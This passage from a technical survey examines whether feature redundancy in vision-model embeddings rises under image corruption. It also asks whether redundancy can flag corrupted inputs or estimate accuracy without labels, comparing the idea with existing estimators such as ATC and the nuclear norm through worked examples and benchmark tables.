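$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If *m* eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, PR is *m*. For the correlation matrix, both sums appear in the derivation above. The numerator is *D*², and the denominator is *D* + *D*(*D* − 1)*R*, so

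$$PR = \frac{D}{1 + (D-1)R}$$

With 512 features and an *R* of 0.01, the participation ratio is 512/6.11, or about 84. A typical correlation of only 0.1 between features is enough to reduce 512 nominal dimensions to about 84 effective ones, because each feature's small overlaps with the 511 others add up.

The participation ratio is computed from *R* and *D* alone, but it shows how uneven the scale of *R* is. With 768 features, raising *R* from 0 to 0.05 reduces the ratio from 768 to about 20, while raising *R* from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the ratio only from about 20 to 10. The threshold of 0.05 that He and colleagues use to identify a corrupted stream could correspond to either change.

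Dividing PR by *D* also helps with comparisons between widths. For the embedding in which every feature has one copy, PR is 256 at a width of 512 and 1,024 at a width of 2,048, so PR/*D* is one half in both cases. For the embedding in which every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the same increase in width adds only about 11 effective dimensions, raising PR from 84 to 95.

Small batches distort this count as well. The following values are for 512 features:

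| Images in batch | Average *R* if features are independent | Lowest possible *R* | PR at the average *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 7 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 56 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 102 |
| 512 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 256 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 487 |

The right answer in every row is 512. Even with as many images as features, the measured participation ratio is only half of it.

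The identity holds only for the correlation matrix. Researchers also compute the participation ratio from the covariance matrix, where features with a large variance count for more. If one of 512 uncorrelated features has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is about 36 from the covariance matrix and 512 from the correlation matrix. Researchers who report a participation ratio should therefore specify which matrix they used.

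### Class mix

Features of a good classifier differ between classes, and these differences create correlations. Suppose that two features are both 2 units higher on average for dogs than for other animals. Within each group, they are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of the images show dogs, the correlation between the features is

$$r = \frac{4p(1-p)}{1 + 4p(1-p)}$$

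This is 0.5 in a batch that is half dogs, 0.26 in a batch with 10% dogs, and zero in a batch with only dogs or no dogs. The model and image quality are the same in all of these batches.

An unbalanced batch lowers the score here, but including fewer classes can raise it. If all images of a class have the same embedding, *K* classes provide only *K* − 1 directions, and the minimum derived for small batches applies with *K* in place of *B*. With 512 features, *R* is then at least 0.50 for three classes, 0.109 for 10 and 0.008 for 100. Real embeddings also vary within classes, so *R* can fall below these values. Still, a CIFAR-10 model can easily have a higher *R* than a CIFAR-100 model because it has fewer classes to separate.

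A mixture of corruptions has the same effect. If fog raises some features and lowers others, a batch of clean and foggy images shows correlations that neither group has alone.

Niu and colleagues encountered the class problem when they tried to minimise redundancy. Applying the penalty to individual images can push images of the same class apart, because their similarity produces some of the correlations. This is another reason they use class averages, which they keep in a feature bank and update as new images arrive. The bank also supplies averages for classes missing from the current batch. Each class then counts once, however common it is. But there is now only one row per class, so with ten classes and 512 features the score again cannot fall below 0.109. The test data also have no labels, so the averages depend on the model's predicted classes, which become less reliable as corruption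 gets worse.

On a benchmark, a researcher can use the true labels instead. Subtracting each class's mean embedding from the embeddings of its images before computing *R* removes the contribution of differences between class means. If *R* rises with corruption severity only when this step is skipped, the class structure of the embedding has changed, and the features have not become more dependent within classes.

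### A protocol for comparable measurements

Most of these effects disappear if the measurement is set up as follows:

1. **Fix the model.** Use the same weights for every condition, and state whether the batch normalisation statistics come from the training or the test images. If they come from the test images, keep the batch size constant there too.
2. **Use the same images at every severity.** The corruption benchmarks make this easy because they contain the same photographs in every version, which also keeps the class mix constant. Measure each corruption type separately.
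3. **Pool at least ten times as many images as features.** For ResNet-18 that means 5,120 images, which brings the chance value of *R* down to 0.0002. Compute one correlation matrix from all of them.
4. **Choose the features once.** Keep those that vary in every condition, and report how many remain.
5. **Centre and scale each feature within each condition,** then report *R*, the average over all pairs, together with *D* and the participation ratio.
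6. **Measure the chance level.** Shuffle each column separately, which destroys any dependence between features but keeps their individual distributions, and compute *R* again.
7. **Repeat the calculation after subtracting class means,** using the true labels.
8. **Estimate the uncertainty** by repeating the measurement on several random halves of the images. Resampling with replacement is less suitable because the repeated images inflate the correlations.

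For a deployed model, steps 2 and 7 are usually impossible, because the images change over time and have no labels. An operator can still keep the number of images constant and compare the score with its usual range on clean data. A rise would mean that the inputs had changed, but the cause could be either corruption or a different mix of classes.

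## Does corruption make features more redundant, and why?

Corruption usually makes features more redundant in the published measurements. Niu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and You and colleagues each found that redundancy rose with corruption severity. The reason is less settled. A corruption that pushes many features together will correlate them if they were initially uncorrelated. But a trained classifier's features are usually correlated already, in which case the same push can lower redundancy before raising it.

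### Redundancy at increasing severity

The broadest survey is the one by You and colleagues, who computed the FRET score on about 50 sub-datasets. Most came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and the score rose consistently with severity. The rest came from four collections in which the style or origin of the pictures changes:

- PACS: seven classes, shown as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches
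- OfficeHome: 65 classes of everyday objects, shown as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs
- VLCS: five classes of photographs from four older datasets
- DomainNet: 345 classes in six styles, with almost 587,000 images

In the survey's comparison of source and target domains, the target domains had higher redundancy scores. This is weaker evidence than the corruption results because the source and target domains contain different pictures. In VLCS, the class mix also varies a lot between domains, which can change a redundancy score by itself.

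The survey covers partly adapted models, because You and colleagues had updated the batch normalisation statistics from the test data. An unadapted network could follow a different curve. The printed score is also uncentred, so it can rise only because images become more alike.

Niu and colleagues avoided both problems by testing a vision transformer, which has no batch normalisation, with a centred score. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, first clean and then with Gaussian noise at each severity, so the class mix was constant and chance correlations were negligible. Redundancy rose at every step, by 3.1 from severity 1 to 2 and by 97.9 from severity 4 to 5.

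Dividing these figures by the transformer's 768 features gives increases in *R* of 0.004 and 0.127. Together, the increases put the score at severity 5 above 101 on the original scale, which corresponds to a participation ratio below 8. This means the embedding effectively varied in fewer than eight directions, although it has to separate 1,000 classes.

The same paper shows redundancy rising in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, but Niu and colleagues computed that score by normalising across the features of each image, so it is not a correlation across images. They did this because about three-quarters of the network's features had an average absolute value below 0.1 on noisy images, and dividing such features by their tiny standard deviations produced extreme values.

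He and colleagues measured *R* on Kinetics50-C, which contains corrupted versions of 2,466 video clips showing 50 kinds of human action. *R* rose clearly with the severity of the corruption, but their plot, too, covers only Gaussian noise.

For the other corruption types, the only evidence comes from the FRET survey, and results for Gaussian noise may not apply to them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer* (Fröhling, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, measured how far ImageNet-C corruptions move the embeddings of a small pretrained DINOv2 model. The shift grew with severity, but its size varied greatly between corruption types. Noise and blur generally moved the embeddings further than weather and digital corruptions did.

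### How a shared shift correlates features

He and colleagues explain the rise with a short theorem. Let *z* be the embedding of a clean input, and suppose corruption changes it to

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha v$$

where *v* is a direction shared by all inputs and α is a random number that sets how far each input moves. In fog, for instance, *v* might raise the features that respond to pale, flat areas and lower those that respond to fine texture. α would then depend on how strongly the fog affects a particular picture. The theorem makes three assumptions:

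1. The clean features have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another.
2. α is independent of *z* and has mean 0 and variance σ², which is above zero.
3. At least two entries of *v* are not zero.

After corruption, the covariance of features *i* and *j* has four parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j) + v_j \operatorname{Cov}(z_i, \alpha) + v_i \operatorname{Cov}(\alpha, z_j) + v_i v_j \operatorname{Var}(\alpha)$$

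The covariance of the clean features is zero because they are uncorrelated, and both terms that mix *z* with α are zero because the two are independent. That leaves σ²*v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*. By the same reasoning, the variance of feature *i* grows from 1 to 1 + σ²*v<sub>i</sub>*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\tilde r_{ij} = \frac{\sigma^2 v_i v_j}{\sqrt{(1 + \sigma^2 v_i^2)(1 + \sigma^2 v_j^2)}}$$

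This is nonzero whenever *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are both nonzero, so at least one pair of features is now correlated, and *R* rises from 0 to a positive value.

With two features, *v* = (1, 1) and σ = 1, each variance doubles to 2 and the covariance is 1. The correlation is therefore 0.5 and *R* is 0.25. If *v* is (1, −1) instead, the correlation is −0.5, but *R* is the same because it squares the correlations. Other values of σ, with *v* = (1, 1), give:

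| Standard deviation of the shift, σ | Correlation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

While the shift is small, *R* grows roughly with the fourth power of σ. This fits the transformer measurements, which rise slowly at first and then steeply, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

The theorem guarantees that *R* increases, but the increase can be too small to notice. If the shift with σ = 1 affects only two of 512 features, *R* rises to 0.000002. If the shift affects all the features equally, it has to supply about 22% of each feature's variance for *R* to reach 0.05.

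σ² is the variance of the shift across inputs, not its average size. Moving every embedding by the same amount adds a constant to each feature and leaves the correlations unchanged. He et al. treat higher severity as higher σ², but on these benchmarks every image at a given severity gets the same corruption settings. Under the theorem, *R* rises only if those settings affect some images more than others. That is plausible, since noise may disturb a picture of a smooth sky more than one of gravel, but their plot of *R* doesn't measure whether this happens.

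The theorem applies more directly to a stream of mixed severities, such as images from an outdoor camera as fog comes and goes. If the shift is proportional to severity and all five levels are equally common, the differences in severity alone give α a variance of 2, with α measured in severity steps.

Independence is another strong assumption. Blur, for example, mostly removes detail, so its effect on an embedding depends on the detail that was there. If blur shrank every feature by 30%, the perturbation would be −0.3*z*, which is determined by *z*, and no correlation would change.

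### When the clean features are already correlated

The theorem's result depends mostly on its first assumption, that the features start out uncorrelated. Uncorrelated features have the lowest possible *R*, so any perturbation that changes their correlations must raise it. A trained classifier's features may be far from uncorrelated even before corruption.

Late in training, networks approach a state called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as a process in which the embeddings of each class move toward their class mean, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but networks show the trend well before that. Fully collapsed embeddings vary in one fewer direction than there are classes (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026), so with ten classes they vary in only nine directions.

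If the variance of a 512-feature embedding is split equally among nine directions and also equally among the features, its participation ratio is 9 and its *R* is about 0.11, the minimum for ten fully collapsed classes.

Corruption that adds independent noise to each feature, with the same variance as the feature itself, makes the features less redundant. The noise leaves the covariance of two different features unchanged but doubles their variances, so every correlation halves. *R* falls to a quarter of its value, about 0.03, and the participation ratio rises from 9 to 34.

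The noise has also caused almost no loss of accuracy. In this example, half the distance between two class means is about 17 times the standard deviation of the noise in any direction, so a classifier that picks the nearest class mean would make essentially no mistakes. To reduce accuracy, a perturbation has to be large along the few directions that separate the classes, and noise spread evenly over 512 directions has very little of its variance there.

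A more general formula covers both this example and the theorem. Suppose a perturbation is independent of the clean embedding and supplies a share *w* of every feature's variance after corruption. Each new correlation is then a weighted average:

$$r_{new} = (1 - w)\, r_{clean} + w\, r_{perturbation}$$

Independent noise has correlations of 0, so it pulls every correlation towards zero. A shift along a single direction has correlations of 1 or −1, but these may have the opposite sign to the clean ones and partly cancel them. The table shows what happens to the nine-direction embedding if the shift is at right angles to all nine:

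| Perturbation | Share of variance after corruption | *R* | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.109 | 9 |
| Independent noise | 50% | 0.027 | 34 |
| Shift in a new direction | 10% | 0.098 | 10 |
| Shift in a new direction | 20% | 0.109 | 9 |
| Shift in a new direction | 50% | 0.276 | 3.6 |

Even the kind of shift in the theorem lowers *R* at first, because a little variance in a tenth direction spreads the embedding more widely. *R* rises above its clean value only when the shift supplies more than 20% of the variance, which is enough for the new direction to dominate.

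If the shift runs along one of the nine directions already in use, *R* rises from the start. This would happen if corruption pushed images towards or away from a particular class by varying amounts, and Niu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They fed the average embedding of all the images to the classifier, which should give the classes similar probabilities for such a mixture. As severity rose, its prediction increasingly favoured particular classes. A shift in the average doesn't change correlations by itself, but it suggests that the noise moves many images in a common direction.

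### Which kind of perturbation do networks produce?

Independent noise on every feature is a useful counterexample but probably a poor model of noisy photographs. The network computes all the features from the same damaged pixels, so their errors are likely to be related. Depth may strengthen this relationship. *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (2017) found that even networks with random weights represent correlated inputs in fewer effective directions as they get deeper.

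None of the three groups that plotted redundancy against severity reported a fall. The closest to contrary evidence is from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They subtracted the activations for corrupted images from those for the clean originals, then counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they carry) were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the differences. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the differences needed more components than the clean activations did. A measure that allows for curved structure in the data gave similar results.

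If corruption moved images along only one direction, one component would be enough, so this result rules out the simplest reading of the theorem. Redundancy could still rise. Suppose one direction carries 30% of the variance of the change, and the other 70% is spread evenly over 511 directions. Reaching 95% then takes about 475 components, yet the participation ratio is only 11. The component count depends heavily on the long tail of small components, while *R* depends mostly on the largest. He and colleagues describe their shared direction as only the dominant part of the shift, which is compatible with a long tail. Leavitt and Morcos also examined activations throughout the network, with an emphasis on early layers, and the perturbation may have a different shape in the embedding.

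The corruption benchmarks allow a more direct test, because every corrupted image has a clean original. A researcher could subtract each clean embedding from its corrupted counterpart, compute the correlations between features in these differences, and compare them with the correlations in the clean embeddings. That would show how much variance the corruption adds, whether that variance lies in new directions, and whether it depends on the clean embedding. Repeating the test for each corruption type would show whether Gaussian noise is typical.

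### Similar images and similar features

Corruption can also make the embeddings of different images (the rows of the feature table) more alike without making the features (the columns) more correlated.

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They measured the variance of its image embeddings within classes and between class means. On all 15 corruption types, both variances fell as severity rose, a pattern they call variance collapse.

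Their explanation also combines a shared shift with noise, but the shift is the same for every image. In a simplified model with two equally common classes, each image has a vector made of four parts:

- a class part, equal to μ for one class and −μ for the other
- an irrelevant part, such as the background, with *d<sub>irr</sub>* entries that are randomly 1 or −1
- a structured shift, *s*δ, where *s* is the severity and δ is the same for all images
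- noise, with *d<sub>noise</sub>* entries that are randomly *s* or −*s*

The model then scales this vector to length 1, as CLIP does with its embeddings. With many images, the variances approach

$$V_{between} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{T}, \qquad V_{within} = \frac{d_{irr} + s^2 d_{noise}}{T}$$

where *T* is the squared length before scaling:

$$T = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{irr} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{noise}\right)$$

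The structured shift adds no variance because it is constant, but it makes the vector longer. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks everything else. For example, with ‖μ‖² = 20, *d<sub>irr</sub>* = 80, ‖δ‖² = 50 and *d<sub>noise</sub>* = 50, increasing *s* from 0 to 1 to 2 reduces the variance between classes from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.04, and the variance within classes from 0.80 to 0.65 to 0.56. In this model, the variance between classes always falls with severity, but the variance within classes falls only if the structured shift is large enough compared with the noise.

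Scaling all the embeddings by the same factor or shifting them all by the same constant doesn't affect correlations. If each entry of the vector counts as a feature, and constant entries are left out, *R* is therefore the same at every severity above zero. So the model explains variance collapse without any rise in redundancy.

An uncentred score could still rise, because the average of unit vectors gets longer as the vectors become more alike. Variance collapse could therefore explain part of the rise in the FRET survey, but it can't explain the rise Niu and colleagues measured, because their transformer score subtracts the means.

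### Does lower redundancy guarantee lower error?

You and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to reduce redundancy, in the form of an upper limit on the error of a model under distribution shift. Let *ĥ* be the classifier with the lowest error on the source training data, and let *h\** be the best possible classifier for the target data. Their bound limits how much worse *ĥ* is than *h\** on the target data:

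$$\epsilon_t(\hat h) - \epsilon_t(h^*) \;\le\; O\left(\sqrt{\lVert \mu_s - \mu_t \rVert^2 + R_s(Z_s)^2 + R_s(Z_t)^2}\right) + C$$

Here ε<sub>t</sub> is the error rate on target data, μ<sub>s</sub> and μ<sub>t</sub> are the mean embeddings of source and target data, and *R<sub>s</sub>*(*Z<sub>s</sub>*) and *R<sub>s</sub>*(*Z<sub>t</sub>*) are their FRET scores. The *O* hides a constant factor. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and its last term is

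$$C = 2\sqrt{\frac{d_v \log(2n_s) - \log \delta}{2n_s}} + 2\gamma$$

where *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of source examples and *d<sub>v</sub>* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of allowed classifiers is. The joint error γ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the set can achieve. You and colleagues conclude that reducing the target score can lower the error, since they had observed higher redundancy on target data than on source data.

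The proof, which You and colleagues give in the supplement, starts from an existing theorem with a different quantity under the square root. Instead of two redundancy scores, it has the squared gap between the source and target covariance matrices, ‖Σ<sub>s</sub> − Σ<sub>t</sub>‖². They add and subtract the identity matrix *I* inside this gap and split it into two parts:

$$\lVert \Sigma_s - \Sigma_t \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert \Sigma_s - I \rVert^2 + \lVert I - \Sigma_t \rVert^2 \;\approx\; R_s(Z_s)^2 + R_s(Z_t)^2$$

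The inequality needs a factor of 2 on the right, but the hidden constant can absorb that. The approximation is much looser, because the covariance gap uses the square root of the sum of squared entries, whereas the FRET score adds up absolute values. If all pairs of 512 features have a correlation of 0.1, the distance from the identity matrix is about 51, but the sum of absolute values is about 26,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound that large is informative only if the hidden constant is tiny. The proof also assumes that both embeddings have a mean of zero, so the difference between their means should vanish from the bound.

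The larger problem is that splitting the gap changes what makes the bound small. The original theorem favours target features whose correlations match those of the source, while the new version favours target features with no correlations at all. An example with two standardised features and a source correlation of 0.6 shows the difference:

| Target correlation | Squared covariance gap (original theorem) | Sum of squared FRET scores (new bound) |
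|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

Lowering the target correlation from 0.8 to 0.6 improves both the covariance gap and the new bound. Lowering it further keeps improving the new bound but makes the covariance gap worse. The original theorem thus supports removing the redundancy that corruption adds, but not the redundancy already present on clean data.

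Even a correct and tight upper bound would not guarantee that lower redundancy means lower error. The bound can fall from 60% to 50% while the actual error rises from 20% to 30%, because both errors are still below their bounds. The bound here may also be high regardless of redundancy. For a two-class linear classifier on 512 features, trained on 50,000 images, the part of *C* that depends on the VC dimension is about 0.49 at 95% confidence.

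The joint error γ is constant for a fixed embedding, so a comparison of bounds can ignore it. But adaptation changes the network that computes the embedding, so it can also change γ. Suppose an encoder replaced every embedding with independent random noise. The source and target means would match and, with enough data, the centred redundancy would be almost zero, so the redundancy terms would be close to their minimum. But no classifier could do better than chance, so with two equally common classes γ would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

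Less extreme changes carry the same risk, because differences between classes also create correlation. In the nine-direction embedding, *R* can't fall below 0.109 unless images of the same class spread out. This may be harmless, as in the noise example, but it may also make the classes overlap. Measuring γ would show which has happened, but that requires target labels, which aren't available during adaptation.

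The bound also limits only the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible classifier on the same embedding. Suppose that before adaptation the model's error is 25% and the best possible error is 10%. If adaptation damages the embedding, these might become 35% and 30%. The model's error would then have risen by 10 points, even though the gap shrank from 15 points to 5.

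## Can redundancy estimate accuracy on unlabelled test data?

Redundancy can help detect that a model's inputs have changed, but there is no good evidence yet that it can estimate accuracy. Detection only requires the redundancy score to leave its usual range, while estimation requires converting that score into an accuracy figure, such as 60%, close to what a labelled test would give. The most direct evidence for detection comes from He and colleagues, who used the mean squared correlation *R* to decide which of two input streams was corrupted.

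### Finding the corrupted stream

He and colleagues used CAV-MAE, a classifier with one encoder for sound, one for video, and a fusion module that maps both into a shared space. They tested it on Kinetics50-C and on VGGSound-C, a set of 14,046 clips in which the source of the sound is visible. They wanted to adapt the corrupted stream strongly and the clean one only slightly, so they first had to determine, without labels, which stream was corrupted.

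When the sound in VGGSound-C was corrupted, entropy and confidence wrongly indicated that the video was the corrupted stream. Sound is the more informative stream in that dataset, and even corrupted sound produced more confident predictions than clean video. But *R* was higher for the corrupted stream on both datasets. He and colleagues also report a strong correlation between *R* and accuracy, though they give no coefficient.

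Confidence may still be useful for monitoring a model. The problem arose from comparing two streams that differ in confidence even when both are clean. An operator can instead compare a stream's confidence with its own record on clean data, and He and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where no such record exists.

Their diagnosis rule flags a stream *m* as corrupted if the following difference is at least 0.05:

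$$\Delta^m = R(Z^m) - \min_n R(Z^n)$$

If the sound scores 0.12 and the video 0.04, Δ is 0.08 for the sound and 0 for the video, so only the sound counts as corrupted. He and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference to their results.

The stream with the lowest score always has a Δ of 0, so the rule can never flag both. It would treat both streams as clean whether both scored 0.04 or both scored 0.12. The experiments didn't test this case because they corrupted only one stream at a time, but heavy rain could easily corrupt a deployed camera and microphone together.

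### What the ablation tests

The diagnosis decides how each stream adapts. A corrupted stream gets a large extra module that trains on the test data. A clean stream gets only a small one, and a penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the source model. He and colleagues call this asymmetric adaptation, and they tested it on Kinetics50-C by removing it and by reversing the roles of the two streams. The table gives accuracy in percent:

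| Version | Corrupted video | Corrupted audio | Alternating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.9 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| Full method | 65.3 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| Without asymmetric adaptation | 54.3 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Roles reversed | 52.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 61.9 |

Reversing the roles lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on average and leaves the model less accurate than it would be without adaptation. If the rule chose at random, reversing it would make no difference on average, so it probably picks the right stream more often than not.

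However, the ablation lowers accuracy by 13.0 points when the video is corrupted and by only 0.7 when the audio is. A much cruder rule would be to treat the video as corrupted every time. If the redundancy rule was right in nearly every batch, the crude rule would score about 65.3% on corrupted video, the same as the redundancy rule, and about 71.8% on corrupted audio, 0.7 points lower. So the ablation shows that the roles matter, but it gives little reason to think that *R* was needed to assign them.

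Two simple checks would settle this. The researchers know which stream they corrupted, so they could count how often the rule picks the right stream. They could also replace *R* with a different signal, such as the drop in confidence from clean data, and rerun the experiment. None of the ablations does this.

Even a perfect diagnosis would not give an accuracy estimate, because the loss of accuracy depends on how much the classifier relies on the corrupted stream. On VGGSound-C, the source model's accuracy ranges from 52.7% to 58.7% across all 15 types of video corruption at the highest severity. With corrupted audio, it ranges from 16.8% to 37.0%. The same rise in *R* could therefore accompany a small loss of accuracy when one stream is corrupted and a large loss when the other is.

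### How existing estimators work

Many methods already estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. None of the ten measures feature redundancy, so the benchmark doesn't show how redundancy would rank, but it does give results that a new score would need to improve on. Four of the ten estimators show the range of approaches.

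**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold on labelled clean data so that the share of images with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right, and 800 of those 1,000 images have a confidence above 0.62. If only 550 of 1,000 foggy images exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 55%. In their experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC fails when a model makes many confident mistakes.

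**The nuclear norm** also takes account of how the predictions spread over the classes. It starts from the prediction matrix *P*, which has one row of class probabilities for each of *n* images and one column for each of *k* classes. The score is the sum of the singular values of *P* (the square roots of the eigenvalues of $P^\top P$), divided by its largest possible value:

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\, n}}$$

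With ten classes and many images, the score is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are equally common. It falls to 0.32 if the model assigns every image to the same class with certainty, and to 0.10 if it gives every class a 10% probability for every image. Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases, so it would not reveal that the model predicts only one class in the second.

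**The dispersion score**, like redundancy, is computed from the embedding. It is the average distance between the mean embedding of the images in each predicted class and the mean of all embeddings. If corruption halved all the distances in the embedding, the dispersion score would fall but *R* would stay the same.

Estimating accuracy from **agreement**, the rate at which two models give the same label, requires several models. For many pairs of models, agreement on shifted data follows a straight line when plotted against agreement on ordinary data, after a suitable transformation. Accuracy tends to follow the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert each model's known accuracy on ordinary data into an estimate for the shifted data.

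### Results on synthetic and natural shifts

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a score and true accuracy across many models. The correlation is 1 if the score puts the models in the right order, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. They used only severity 5 of ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, a smaller version with 200 classes. The two averages in the table come from their published figures.

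| Dataset | ATC | Nuclear norm | Dispersion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| *Average of the four corruption sets* | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
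| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from new hospitals) | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.64 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| *Average of all 25 other datasets* | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

All four do worse on average outside the corruption benchmarks, and nearly all the evidence on redundancy comes from those benchmarks. A good result for redundancy on CIFAR-10-C would therefore be weak evidence that it is useful under natural shifts.

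Confidence fails on CelebA, for example, because most blond people in its training photographs are women. Models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. Dispersion does better than ATC on CelebA and Camelyon17. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it scores 0.78, and none of the other nine estimators scores above 0.7. These results are the best reason to keep studying scores computed from the embedding, which can sometimes capture information that the model's outputs don't. But dispersion scores −0.85 on CivilComments, a set of online comments, where it ranks the models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy.

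No label-free score can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that estimators usually assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that, without some assumption linking the old data to the new, more unlabelled inputs give more information about the inputs but not about how labels relate to them. If a hospital changed its definition of a disease, a model would compute the same embeddings from the same scans, so their redundancy would stay the same, but the model's accuracy would change. Corruption benchmarks avoid this problem because a corrupted photograph keeps its label.

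### One model on many test sets

The rankings above compare models, whereas an operator wants to follow one model across different test sets. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested both. For a single model, they computed each score on all 95 versions of ImageNet-C (19 corruption types at five severities) and measured how well a straight line related the score to accuracy. The fit, *R*², is 1 if the line is perfect. (It has nothing to do with the redundancy score *R*.)

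Averaged over five models, *R*² was 0.981 for the nuclear norm and 0.859 for ATC. One network, ConvNeXt, lowered ATC's average with an *R*² of only 0.409. If accuracy across the test sets has a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is about 2.8 points at an *R*² of 0.981 and about 7.5 points at 0.859.

The nuclear norm is therefore excellent at tracking one model's accuracy across ImageNet-C, although it was mediocre at ranking models on the same benchmark in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The choice of models explains part of this difference. In a different, larger set of models, Deng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the nuclear norm and accuracy on heavily blurred ImageNet photographs.

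They also tested SoftmaxCorr, a closely related measure of overlap between the model's outputs instead of its features. It computes the *k* × *k* matrix $P^\top P / n$, whose off-diagonal entries are large when the model often splits its probability between the same two classes. The score is the cosine similarity between this matrix and a diagonal matrix of expected class frequencies, so less overlap gives a higher score. Its average *R*² on ImageNet-C was 0.862, about the same as ATC's.

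That result is encouraging for redundancy, but overlap between features is less closely linked to accuracy than overlap between outputs. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so the scores depend on at most ten directions in the embedding. A shift along any of the other 502 or more directions changes no class score and therefore no prediction. If such a shift affects every feature and varies enough between images, *R* can in principle rise almost to 1 while accuracy stays the same. (A model with 1,000 classes and 512 features may have no such spare directions.) These shifts don't affect confidence, the nuclear norm or SoftmaxCorr, which are computed from the outputs.

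### What a fair test would look like

Severity is the main thing to control for. Niu and colleagues report that an unadapted vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 3 ranges from 33% for frost to 75% for contrast. The average over the 15 corruption types is 53.8%, and guessing that figure for every type would be wrong by 11.4 points on average. A redundancy score that only tracks severity can't do better than this, so the test has to show that *R* separates frost from contrast at the same severity. The plot by You and colleagues can't show this because it relates redundancy to corruption level, not to accuracy. Deng and colleagues' fits also pool all five severities, so part of their high *R*² comes from severity alone.

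*R* is not on an accuracy scale, so estimating accuracy from it requires a fitted curve. An operator could fit the curve by corrupting labelled clean images, since the labels stay correct. But the operator doesn't know which corruption will turn up later, so the test should fit the curve on some corruption types and measure its error on others. It would be best to leave out whole groups, such as all the noise types. Gaussian and impulse noise have almost the same effect on the transformer's accuracy (51.5% and 50.4%), so a curve fitted on one would easily predict the other.

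Natural shifts are a harder test. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines on ImageNet-C and checked them on six other datasets, including sketches and objects photographed from unusual angles. The nuclear norm results stayed close to their line, but the ATC results deviated from theirs on the sketches and the unusual angles.

The results should include the average error in accuracy points as well as a rank correlation. Suppose the true accuracies on four test sets are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and the estimates are 60%, 58%, 56% and 54%. The rank correlation is 1, but the estimates are off by 18 points on average. *R*² can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues found a case where it was 0.88 although the score ran in the wrong direction, with a rank correlation of −0.91. In another, a few outliers raised it to 0.91 when the rank correlation was 0.48.

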